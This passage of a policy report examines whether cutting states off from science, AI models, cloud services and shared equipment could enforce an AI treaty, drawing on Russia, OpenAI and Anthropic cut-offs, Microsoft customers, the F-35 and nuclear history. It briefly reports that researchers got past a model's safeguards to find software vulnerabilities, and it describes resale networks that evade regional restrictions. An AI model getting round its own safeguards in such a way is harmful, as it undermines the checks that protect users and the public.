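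Foreign researchers caused little of this drop. Citations from outside Russia fell by about 2 per cent, which could easily be chance, while citations from inside Russia fell by about 42 per cent. Sánchez Bachiller attributes the drop to Russian economists publishing less. After the invasion, they published 9.4 per cent fewer journal papers than foreign economists with similar records. That seems too small to explain a 42 per cent fall in citations, so something else may have changed too, such as which Russian journals the database covered.

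Sánchez Bachiller also notes that these economists' output of working papers and books didn't fall significantly, and suggests that they did as much research as before but had trouble getting it into international journals. I don't find this convincing. The estimated fall in working papers and books is about 9.5 per cent, almost the same as for journal papers, but with a much wider margin of error. Total output fell by about 14 per cent, so Russian economists may have been doing less research.

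### The turn towards China

In 2021, 10.1 per cent of Russian papers had an American co-author and 10 per cent had a German one. By 2023 these shares had fallen to 6.7 and 5.4 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian research ‘increasingly isolated’ amid Ukraine war*. China's share rose from 7.1 per cent in 2021 to 7.7 per cent in 2022, and China became Russia's largest partner.

China became Russia's biggest collaborator mostly because Russia's joint work with other countries shrank. Science|Business' *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties* reports that the number of joint papers with China was roughly flat. Orlova gives China a much larger share, 22 per cent by 2026, but probably counts only Russia's international papers. Times Higher Education reports that about two-thirds of Russian output had only domestic authors, so China's 7.7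 per cent of all papers would be about 23 per cent of the international ones. If Orlova's figure is a share of international papers, it doesn't show any growth in China's role since 2022.

However, joint papers may understate China's importance, because China also sells Russia scientific equipment and lets Russian theorists use its experimental facilities. Since 2022, Moscow State University has signed more than 80 joint project agreements with Chinese partners, and Skoltech has signed more than 15 agreements with Chinese universities and research centres. Russian collaboration with India has also intensified, continuing a trend that began well before the war.

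Russia could do this because a large scientific power hadn't joined the exclusion. A state leaving an AI treaty would have no equivalent partner if both the United States and China were members and enforced the cut-off. But if one of them left, other states that wanted to leave could turn to it for chips and models.

### Lost people and missing equipment

*The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) tracks moves between countries using the addresses on Scopus papers. From 2022 to 2024, Russia had a net loss of about 0.8 per cent of its active researchers a year. Physics, computer science and mathematics were among the worst affected fields. Most of those who left went to Germany, the United States and Switzerland.

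These losses can't explain most of the fall in publishing. Even if the people who left had written five times as many papers as the average researcher, losing 0.8 per cent of researchers would reduce output by only about 4 per cent.

Orlova estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists left in total, and says that about 30 per cent of staff in certain laboratories at top universities changed their affiliation. For *The great Russian brain drain* (2023), Novaya Gazeta Europe's reporters compared staff lists from ten leading universities before and after the invasion. They found 2,300 academics who no longer worked there, then searched online profiles to see which of them had moved abroad.

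Ding reports a larger exodus, with more than 5,500 scholars leaving Russia in 2023 alone, but this figure has two problems. The study's printed definition counts someone as having left only if every paper they have published since 2014 has a foreign address, which would exclude a physicist who published from Moscow until 2021 and from Berlin in 2023. The statistical model also implies that departures in 2023 were about 9,150 above the earlier trend, which is more than the total Ding counted. Taken literally, this means the number of departures without the war would have been negative.

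Ding also found that the number of scholars publishing within Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. But the sample includes only people who had published before 2014, so some of them would have retired by then, and no younger scientists could replace them in the count.

Orlova describes a significant return of scientists to Russia because of visa problems and a crowded Western job market, but gives no number. The Bell's *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?* reports research that found no more than 8 per cent of wartime emigrants overall had returned since summer 2023.

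There is less evidence about equipment. Mancini, Conteduca and Borin estimate that the war and sanctions reduced total exports to Russia between March and December 2022 by a third, compared with what would otherwise have happened. That figure covers all kinds of products, so it doesn't show how many laboratories went without instruments. Scientists could also have kept old equipment running for a while, which would delay the worst effects.

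### Separating exclusion from the war

Measuring the effect of exclusion alone would require a second Russia that was also at war but kept its foreign partners, so researchers have to use imperfect comparisons.

*Geo-political conflicts, economic sanctions and international knowledge flows* (Makkonen and Mitze, 2021) examines the sanctions that the EU and Russia imposed on each other from 2014. It compares joint papers by EU and Russian authors with joint papers by other countries. The sanctions reduced the rate of EU–Russian papers by 15 to 70 per cent, depending on the comparison group and the field.

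| Study | What it compares Russia with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Science study summarised by LSE | Its own earlier output | Many other things changed in 2022 |
| Ding | Its own trend since 2000 | Only two years of data after the invasion |
| Lovakov | Its own earlier migration rate | A move shows up only when the scientist publishes again |
| Makkonen and Mitze | Joint papers by other countries | Covers the sanctions of 2014, not those of 2022 |
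| Sánchez Bachiller | Papers in the same journal issue and similar foreign authors | Covers only economics |

Publication delays affect all of these studies. A scientist who moved in spring 2022 may not have published from the new address until 2023 or later. Ding tried moving the start of the effect back by a year and got similar results, but this can't make up for how little data there is from after the invasion.

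The number of papers recorded in databases can also fall when scientists are doing as much research as before. For decades, Pleiades Publishing has produced English versions of the Russian Academy's journals in partnership with Springer Nature. It plans to wind the partnership down by the end of 2026. If the same papers then appear only in Russian, international databases may miss many of them, and Russian output would appear to fall again.

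Sánchez Bachiller's design handles these problems best. It compares papers from the same journal issue, which allows for differences in age, topic and quality, and its data run to 2025. But it still measures the effect of everything that happened to people with a Russian address, including repression and the strain of living in a country at war. Economists also need no expensive equipment, so losing laboratories and shared machines would have hurt other scientists more. The 9.4 per cent fall in journal papers is a reasonable estimate of the combined effect on economists, but the part due to exclusion could be much smaller.

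### The boycott after the First World War

Economic historians have better evidence from an earlier break in international scientific cooperation. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. Allied scientists then boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers to punish them for supporting the war. Communication between the two sides remained disrupted until 1926.

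Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used lists of the world's university scientists and papers from 160 leading journals to measure the effect of the First World War. After 1914, the share of citations to recent enemy research fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations of home research. Citations of the enemy's pre-war papers didn't fall in the same way. Scientists therefore seem to have been unaware of the new research, since a political refusal to cite the enemy would have affected old papers too.

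It is usually hard to show that access to the best research makes scientists more productive, because the most productive scientists may simply cite each other a lot, as the three economists explain in an article for VoxEU. The war let them test the effect of access because it cut some scientists off from the work they relied on and left others largely unaffected.

American biochemists, for example, had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists relied on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. Both groups lived in the same country, so the war's general disruption should have affected them about equally. The overall result also held when Iaria and colleagues allowed for separate changes over time in each field in each camp, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons.

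Losing access to the very best research did the most damage. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times more among the more productive half of scientists than among the less productive half.

Part of the 30 per cent fall came from the war itself, so it doesn't measure the effect of the boycott alone. Russian science also may not have lost as much after 2022. Foreign citations of Russian economists hardly fell, and scientists can now find many new papers online. Iaria and colleagues point out that leading research is far cheaper to get than it was a century ago.

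An AI treaty could recreate some of the older problem, because companies don't publish everything about their best models. A state that depended on those models would be like the American biochemists. The United States would be more like the biologists, because its researchers could keep using leading models built at home.

### Costs to the countries that cut ties

The American biochemists were on the side that later organised the boycott, so it was supposed to favour them. Countries that cut off a strong scientific country also lose access to its discoveries. Before the war, German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry.

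Losing some joint work with Russia after 2022 made little difference to American science as a whole. Before then, Russian scientists contributed to 3.9 per cent of the papers in Scopus, and about a tenth of Russian papers had an American co-author, so US-Russian papers made up roughly 0.4 per cent of the world's papers. But some groups lost partners who were hard to replace, including groups at CERN that had to train new people to run Russian-built detectors.

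Western scientists can't replace Arctic measurements from Russia with measurements made elsewhere. Russia has about half of the Arctic Ocean's coastline and a great deal of permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. Measurements in Canada can't show how quickly the ground in Siberia is thawing. Russian work on permafrost with the Chinese Academy of Sciences continued normally after the invasion, so Chinese scientists kept access to data that many Western scientists lost.

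Social scientists have a similar problem. Almost all Western-funded joint fieldwork in Russia has stopped, and Orlova warns that outsiders now know much less about what is happening in the country. Members of an AI treaty might regret this kind of loss even more, because if their researchers stopped working with colleagues in a state that had left, the members would lose one of the easiest ways to notice that state preparing a dangerous training run.

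In space research, the losses depended on the project. Germany switched off its own X-ray telescope on a Russian spacecraft, so it lost new observations too. The United States kept working with Russia on the International Space Station, where NASA considered Russia hard to replace. Joint astronomy papers involving NASA continued to increase, while joint particle physics papers involving the US Department of Energy fell sharply. As at ITER, governments seem to have made exceptions where they would have lost the most by cutting Russia off.

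### Damage to research and effects on policy

Exclusion almost certainly damaged Russian research, especially in fields that depend on large foreign machines. But the best estimates can't separate the effects of exclusion from those of repression and war. Russia still has a working scientific system, now with more state control and closer links to China.

It is easier to judge whether Russia changed its policy, because the war was still going on in 2026. Scientific exclusion was a small part of the pressure on Russia. Much broader restrictions on trade and finance had not persuaded the Kremlin to stop, so losing access to journals and laboratories was unlikely to do so. The cut-offs might have made some later decision slightly harder, but there is no sign that they changed the decision to continue the war.

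Russian scientists had little power to turn their losses into political pressure. More than 9,000 signed an open letter against the war in February 2022, about six times the number of early signatories to the petition to keep Austria in CERN. Austria's chancellor could stop the withdrawal, but in Russia, FSB officers have pressed signatories of the letter to remove their names and threatened them with dismissal or prosecution.

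The Russian government has also used the break with the West to increase its control over science. It has tightened security checks on foreign contacts and pushed students towards engineering courses that serve the arms industry. Orlova argues that exclusion accelerated this change but wasn't its only cause. If a state left an AI treaty to race ahead and was cut off, its government might likewise direct its best researchers into its own AI programme. Exclusion would then slow their work but also leave them fewer alternatives to working on the programme.

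## Recorded cases of switching off compute, models and shared equipment

A user can lose access to a computer in another country in an evening, whereas Russian scientists lost their foreign partners over months and years, as contracts ran out and publishers stopped selling to them. Companies and governments have withdrawn AI models, cloud services and shared equipment from users several times since 2019. In each case one company, institute or government made the decision, so these cases are better evidence of whether a cut-off works than of whether a treaty's members would agree to impose one.

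### What the user holds and who can take it away

| What the user has | Who can stop it | How fast | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account, such as a chatbot login | The company running the service | Minutes | Open another account under another name |
| A key to a model's API | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Minutes | Send requests through a middleman |
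| A cloud tenancy, meaning rented storage and computing | The cloud company | Minutes to days | Move to another provider, if it still has its data |
| The machine itself | Whoever controls the building | At once for the holder, slowly for anyone else | Keep running it |

When a university's software sends a request through an API, it attaches a key that identifies the customer. To cut the university off, the developer only has to refuse the key.

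A cloud customer's programs and files sit on the provider's machines, so if the provider suspends the tenancy without warning, the customer can lose its data as well as its computing time.

The people who physically hold a machine have an advantage over an owner abroad. The owner can send a command to shut it down, but the people in the building can unplug the network cable and reset the passwords. Without something like the kill switches that some treaty drafters propose, the owner can mostly just stop sending software updates and spare parts, which could take years to have much effect.

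### Blocking users in China

OpenAI never officially offered its models in mainland China, but Chinese developers reached its API by routing requests through other countries. In June 2024 OpenAI sent them memos saying it would start blocking this traffic in July, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Chen, in the South China Morning Post, gave the start date as 9 July. GZERO Media pointed out that no government had forced OpenAI to do this.

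The developers had about two weeks to find a replacement. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, which make competing models, immediately posted notices inviting them to switch. A country with its own AI companies may therefore lose little when a foreign company cuts it off, and those companies gain customers.

Blocking a location doesn't stop a company that has offices elsewhere. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from barred regions, including China, kept using its services through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 it barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. The ban applied wherever the organisation was based and could also cover customers who used Anthropic's models through another company's cloud.

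Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that an unnamed executive told the Financial Times the ban could cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". That is some evidence that an AI company will give up paying customers to enforce a restriction. But Anthropic chose this policy and had argued for tougher controls on China for years. A company might be much less willing to lose the same money because a treaty council had voted to cut off one of its best markets.

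Users in China still gain access despite the restrictions. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Anthropic's Claude models (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that some resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or the United States, which then sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division. The article also claims that tens of thousands of resellers operate across China, but this figure deserves some caution because the article summarises a Korean newspaper's account of The Information's reporting. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the security company Team Cymru has separately counted more than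 80,000 relay servers that help users in China get around the restrictions.

Evasion on this scale would weaken a treaty's threat to withdraw model access. An engineer who wants help with code can buy it from a reseller and hardly notice the ban. But resold access would be a poor basis for a national AI programme, because the developer can close a resold account at any time and a government ministry would have to trust an unknown middleman with whatever it sent. Resellers also can't supply a model that the developer offers only to a few approved organisations.

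### The United States withdraws a model from foreigners

The most abrupt cut-off of frontier models was the US government's in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later the government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

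Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were down worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. A law firm's account, Mondaq's *License To Model*, says the government had allowed only 90 minutes.

The government acted after hearing that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, though the company had an interest in saying so. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

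One government department cut off access worldwide in an evening, without notice and without any foreign state having done anything wrong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that a private letter of this kind didn't require review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). The letter required a licence for any "export, re-export or domestic transfer" of the models, according to Axios reporting quoted in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026).

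The episode also affected OpenAI, which had received no such order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would at first release GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, because the government had asked it to. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes this as a response to government pressure. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

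This makes the American threat to cut off a member that leaves an AI treaty very believable. It also makes access to American models a less attractive benefit, because a member that kept every promise could still lose it over a problem between the US government and an American company.

The order was also very imprecise. It was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because Anthropic had no way to tell the two groups apart. Tech Policy Press calls export controls a "blunt tool" for restricting a model, and the R Street Institute argues that they work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered parts. That seems only half right, because Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, and both models were off within hours.

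A treaty could deal with part of this problem in advance by requiring members' universities, ministries and companies to register before using a shared model. The developer could then shut out one country's institutions and leave the others connected. Shutting out individual subscribers would be harder, because a company with hundreds of millions of chatbot customers can't easily tell French citizens from foreigners living in France. The treaty would also have to say which of them should lose access.

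Losing Fable 5 for eighteen days probably did little lasting damage, because Anthropic's other models kept working. A permanent ban on every model from every member's companies would be a much larger penalty than any recorded case.

### Renting chips in a third country

Chinese companies have also shown how a state can use chips it can't buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips after the United States restricted chip sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*. Data centres in those countries could rent computing time to Chinese customers, apparently legally.

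In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against getting round US chip restrictions through data centres in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers access through an intermediary (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

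The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company could still rent about 760 of them at a data centre without triggering the requirement. By the figures in MIRI's draft treaty, that many chips would reach the treaty's training limit in about fifteen days. A rule that stops a Chinese company from renting a frontier cluster would therefore be far too loose for a treaty like MIRI's.

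The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, needs American permission to start renting its chips to a restricted company. The United States can't turn off the machines itself, so its influence presumably depends on the owner wanting to buy more chips later and avoid legal trouble. An owner with another supplier, or with a government willing to protect it, could ignore the rule.

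Closing this gap took about three years from the bureau's October 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" based in China. The bureau now claims that the 2023 wording already prohibited rentals. But *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. WilmerHale also notes the odd statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which it reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Since one government needed three years to agree that renting a chip should count as getting one, a treaty council that took up the question after a member left would probably settle it too late, and treaty drafters would do better to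 answer it in the text.

### Three Microsoft customers

Three cases from 2025 show what can happen when an organisation keeps its email and files with a foreign cloud company. The first began in February, when the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

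Microsoft disputes part of this story, saying that it never suspended its services to the court and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. It is therefore unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision about his account. By October the court was planning to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package, rather than risk another disconnection.

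On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara a few days later because of the sanctions. Nayara complained that it could no longer reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences and neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It went to court in Delhi and moved its email to an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services by the end of the month, before the court had ruled.

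Microsoft had a lot of other business in India and may have wanted to avoid a long legal fight there. A treaty that asked a cloud company to cut off a large country would run into the same difficulty, because the company's local staff, offices and contracts would be within reach of that country's courts.

The third customer had time to prepare for the cutoff. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft investigated and said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of a Dutch data centre within days of the August article, and its sources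 said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft could stop the unit using its services, but seven weeks of public controversy had given the unit plenty of warning. A treaty with a twelve-month notice period would give a departing state far longer to prepare. Microsoft also withdrew only some of the services it sold to the ministry, and no other cloud company had to refuse the work.

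### A telescope that Russia held but couldn't run

A country can hold a shared machine and still be unable to use it. Germany's eROSITA telescope went into space in 2019 on a Russian spacecraft, alongside a Russian X-ray telescope. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German team put eROSITA into safe mode, which stopped its observations. By then it had completed four of eight planned surveys of the whole sky.

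The two countries had agreed that each side's scientists would get the data from one half of the sky. So switching off the telescope stopped new observations for both, but each kept the data it already had. Years later, the German team was still publishing results from its half.

In June 2022 Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, said he had ordered the restart of eROSITA without Germany's consent. Russian scientists, including Rashid Sunyaev, who led the Russian side of the science, objected that operating the telescope without the people who built it could damage it. eROSITA stayed off, while the Russian telescope beside it kept working.

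Russia controlled the spacecraft but lacked the skill to run one very unusual instrument safely. A state that seized a shared AI cluster would have less trouble running it, because data centres mostly use standard chips and software. The United States, China and several other countries have plenty of engineers who can operate such systems, though a small host country might have to hire some.

### Turkey and the F-35

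Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme is the clearest case of a government losing a place in a joint technology project after repeated warnings. Turkey joined the American-led fighter jet project in 2002. It planned to buy about 100 aircraft, and Turkish companies made parts for the whole fleet. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The United States feared that the system's radar would help Russia learn how to detect the F-35, and warned Turkey that it couldn't have both.

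The first S-400 parts arrived in Turkey in July 2019, and within a week the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 program. The removal was easy to enforce for the aircraft because the jets already built for Turkey were still in the United States. Washington kept them there and sent the Turkish pilots home.

Replacing Turkey as a supplier was slower. Its companies made more than 900 parts, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million to move the work elsewhere. It first aimed to finish by March 2020, but some Turkish companies were still supplying parts in 2022 under existing contracts. The Pentagon estimated that Turkey stood to lose more than $9 billion in work over the life of the programme. Turkey, which had already paid about $1.4 billion, also stood to lose the aircraft.

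On these figures, the work Turkey lost was worth at least fifteen times what its removal cost the United States. That ratio is about as favourable as a forfeiture threat is likely to get, but the threat still failed. Turkey took delivery of the S-400 and kept it, even after the United States also imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency in December 2020.

Turkey's government may have doubted at first that the United States would carry out its threat against a NATO ally. It also had reasons for buying the S-400 that don't appear in the Pentagon's figures, including its relations with Russia and its anger at the terms the United States had offered for an American system. As in the case of John Marshal's son, the side making the threat could estimate what the other side would lose, but not how much the other side cared about losing it.

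Turkey then spent heavily on alternatives. Its own fighter, the KAAN, first flew in February 2024, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain. But the KAAN prototypes fly on American engines, so Turkey still depends on the United States, which removed it from the F-35 program. President Erdoğan kept asking to rejoin, including at a White House meeting with Donald Trump in September 2025, but American law requires Turkey to get rid of its S-400 missiles first. Six years of exclusion had given Turkey a reason to negotiate, which the original threat had not, but at the end of 2025 it still had the missiles and no F-35s.

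### Europe's shared supercomputers

The closest existing arrangement to pooled compute is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. EuroHPC owns the most powerful machines it buys under its 2021 regulation. A *hosting entity*, usually a national computing centre, installs and runs each machine under a hosting agreement.

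The Finnish centre CSC operates LUMI, an earlier EuroHPC machine, in Kajaani in northern Finland. Half its computing time belongs to EuroHPC. The other half goes to a group of countries that helped pay for the machine, and each country's share depends on its contribution.

EuroHPC's half is open to researchers whose institutions are in an EU country or a country associated with a relevant EU programme. Reviewers must approve a project and award it a fixed amount of time before CSC opens an account, which the researcher uses over the internet. If the researcher's country lost its status, its institutions could be shut out of the next round of awards without anyone having to expel them. CSC could also close existing accounts in minutes if the rules allowed it.

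Suppose instead that Finland left and kept LUMI for itself. The other countries would still have their contracts and could take the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. But the processors, power supply and staff are all in Kajaani, so Finland could disconnect every foreign user the same afternoon. A judgment against it a year or two later wouldn't give those users back the computing time they had lost.

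The 2021 regulation lets EuroHPC transfer ownership of a newer machine to its host, sell the machine or decommission it, but no sooner than five years after it passes its acceptance test. That timing suits scientific computing, because a five-year-old supercomputer is usually close to replacement, but it does not protect against a host that wants the machine in its first year, when it is worth the most.

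EuroHPC places its machines in several countries, so a host that left could take only the machines on its own territory. An AI treaty could do the same, but a training run that needs most of the chips at once would be harder to spread over distant sites. Members would have to choose between one large cluster that its host could seize and several smaller ones that are less useful for building a frontier model.

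## Knowledge, trained weights and people that stay with the leaver

An operator can close a country's account on a shared cluster in minutes, but it can't take back what that country's engineers learned while the account was open. Governments have had the same problem with nuclear technology. The Soviet Union and Canada each helped another country's nuclear programme and later withdrew that help, but both recipients carried on with what they already had.

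### What China had when the Soviet experts left

In October 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons. Shen and Xia (2012) reconstruct the deal from Chinese and Russian archives in *Between Aid and Restriction*. Moscow promised equipment for enriching uranium, the uranium compound needed to start the plant, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Soviet specialists helped choose sites, design factories and install machinery. Between 1955 and 1959, 233 of them worked on the design and construction of China's nuclear plants, and about 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering.

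The Soviet Union also withheld some nuclear knowledge from China. Its weapons experts could discuss only the parts of a 1951 bomb design that they had worked on themselves. It didn't share its best technology for gaseous diffusion, the process China planned to use to enrich uranium.

Relations worsened after China shelled islands off Taiwan in 1958 without consulting Moscow. By one account, the teaching model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year, pending an order to send it. In June 1959 Moscow told China that it was holding the model back. By 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in China's nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints, though some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

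The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear projects, but only nine were complete that September. Nine had to shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials, and Chinese engineers often had to restart others from the beginning. China still tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, about four years after the last experts left. This took a little over five years from its 1959 plan, which had allowed eight.

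Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but didn't weaken Mao's determination to have the bomb, and may even have strengthened it. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model a "blunder". It came too late to stop the project, and it left Moscow with no leverage.

Because the Soviet Union delivered training, designs and basic equipment early, Chinese engineers could work out much of the rest by 1960. An AI treaty that began by training a member's engineers and helping it build data centres would lose leverage over that member in the same way. The case can't show whether a threat to cut off aid would have worked, because China wasn't leaving a treaty and the Soviet Union wasn't trying to keep it in one.

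### India's reactor and Khan's centrifuges

Canada gave India a research reactor called CIRUS, which started up in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976.

India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010. It also finished a power reactor in Rajasthan that Canadian engineers had left incomplete, and built more of the same general type. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis says he thinks India applied some of the knowledge from its civilian nuclear programme to its weapons.

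The penalty didn't last, either. American law required a halt in nuclear exports to India after its 1998 tests, but in 2006 Congress let the president exempt India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India regained access to American nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, although the exemption doesn't cover any future test.

Pakistan got much of its enrichment technology through one metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that supplied URENCO, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. He went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good idea of which firms sold the parts, and then ran the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

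Even if URENCO had refused to deal with Pakistan ever again, it would not have recovered anything that Khan took. A joint AI laboratory would face this risk with every member's staff, whom it would have invited to work there.

### How far blueprints go

There is also good evidence that a country can do little with designs alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb depends on skills that people learn by doing it. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, those skills would be lost when they died. A later generation would have to reinvent much of the weapon, even with physics textbooks.

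*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of research, describes how the Soviet Union copied the American plutonium bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists had Stalin's full support but still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Much of that time went on producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, but the Soviet designers also had to develop the practical skills themselves.

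Britain had an even better start, because some of its scientists had worked on the original bomb. A 1946 law then cut Britain off from American help. Its copy also took longer than the original and was significantly different.

Michael Dennis adds an example in which nobody withheld anything. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers had full access to the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but they had never built a weapon and were trying new designs and materials. Their first two tests failed, and one explosion was too weak to knock down the tower holding the device.

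Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design from China in 1982, with enough enriched uranium for two weapons, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network, but had got little of it working by the time it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003.

A state that leaves with a joint laboratory's documents should have a harder time than one that leaves with the laboratory's staff. Michael Dennis thinks that missing skills usually make a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but don't stop it. He also points out that skills can become easier to buy. A common method of copying DNA once needed a technician with unusually good hands, but now a laboratory can buy a machine for it. Software can similarly make AI skills easier to obtain.

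MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about decay describes a world in which everyone has stopped building the weapon, which makes it less reassuring for an AI treaty. A state that left the treaty to race ahead would start practising again at once, so its engineers would keep and improve their skills. Decay would matter more if the treaty had stopped frontier training everywhere for ten years. The leaver's experts would then be out of practice too, unless they had worked in the one laboratory still permitted to do such training.

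### Rights to demand things back

Some nuclear agreements give the supplier a right to take back benefits the other country would otherwise keep. Under American law, the United States needs a formal agreement with a country before it can export reactors or their fuel. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), an agreement with a country that has no recognised right to nuclear weapons must let the United States demand its material and equipment back in two cases. These are if the country explodes a nuclear device or if it ends its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The right also covers any plutonium made with that material and equipment, but not what the country's engineers have learned.

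The 2007 agreement with India shows how negotiators can weaken such a right. Before asking for its property back, the United States must give notice that it is ending the agreement and must stop cooperating. It loses the right if it does not ask before the agreement ends, normally a year after the notice. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found no other American nuclear cooperation agreement with this limit. It quotes the American official Nicholas Burns as saying of the right, "it is a choice; it is not automatic". In answers published by the Arms Control Association, the State Department maintained that it could take both of the first steps at once and immediately ask for unused fuel back.

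The same agreement also helped India prepare for a cut-off. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve that could cover disruptions over the whole life of India's reactors. If supplies still stopped, the two governments would ask countries such as Russia, France and Britain to help restore them. A spokesperson for India's ruling party said in 2008 that the reserve would keep the reactors running even if other countries ended cooperation after an Indian nuclear test. Letting members of an AI treaty stockpile chips would similarly weaken a threat to cut off their supply.

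The United States has not, in any well-known case, used this right to take back a reactor or its fuel against the holder's wishes. Doing so would be hard, because a reactor that has run for years is radioactive and built into its site, and removing anything from it requires permission to enter the country. Other transfers have happened by consent or after a defeat. The United States and Russia have taken back highly enriched uranium from many research reactors whose owners agreed to part with it. Libya let American and British officials ship its centrifuge equipment out in 2004. Inspectors removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium after it lost the 1991 Gulf War.

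Under its statute, the IAEA can similarly stop assisting a state that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem, and can withdraw the material and equipment it supplied. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran, the agency's board halted or restricted 22 of 55 technical aid projects that involved the country. Iran went on enriching uranium. Its enrichment programme didn't depend on the withheld help, since its early centrifuge designs had come from Khan's network.

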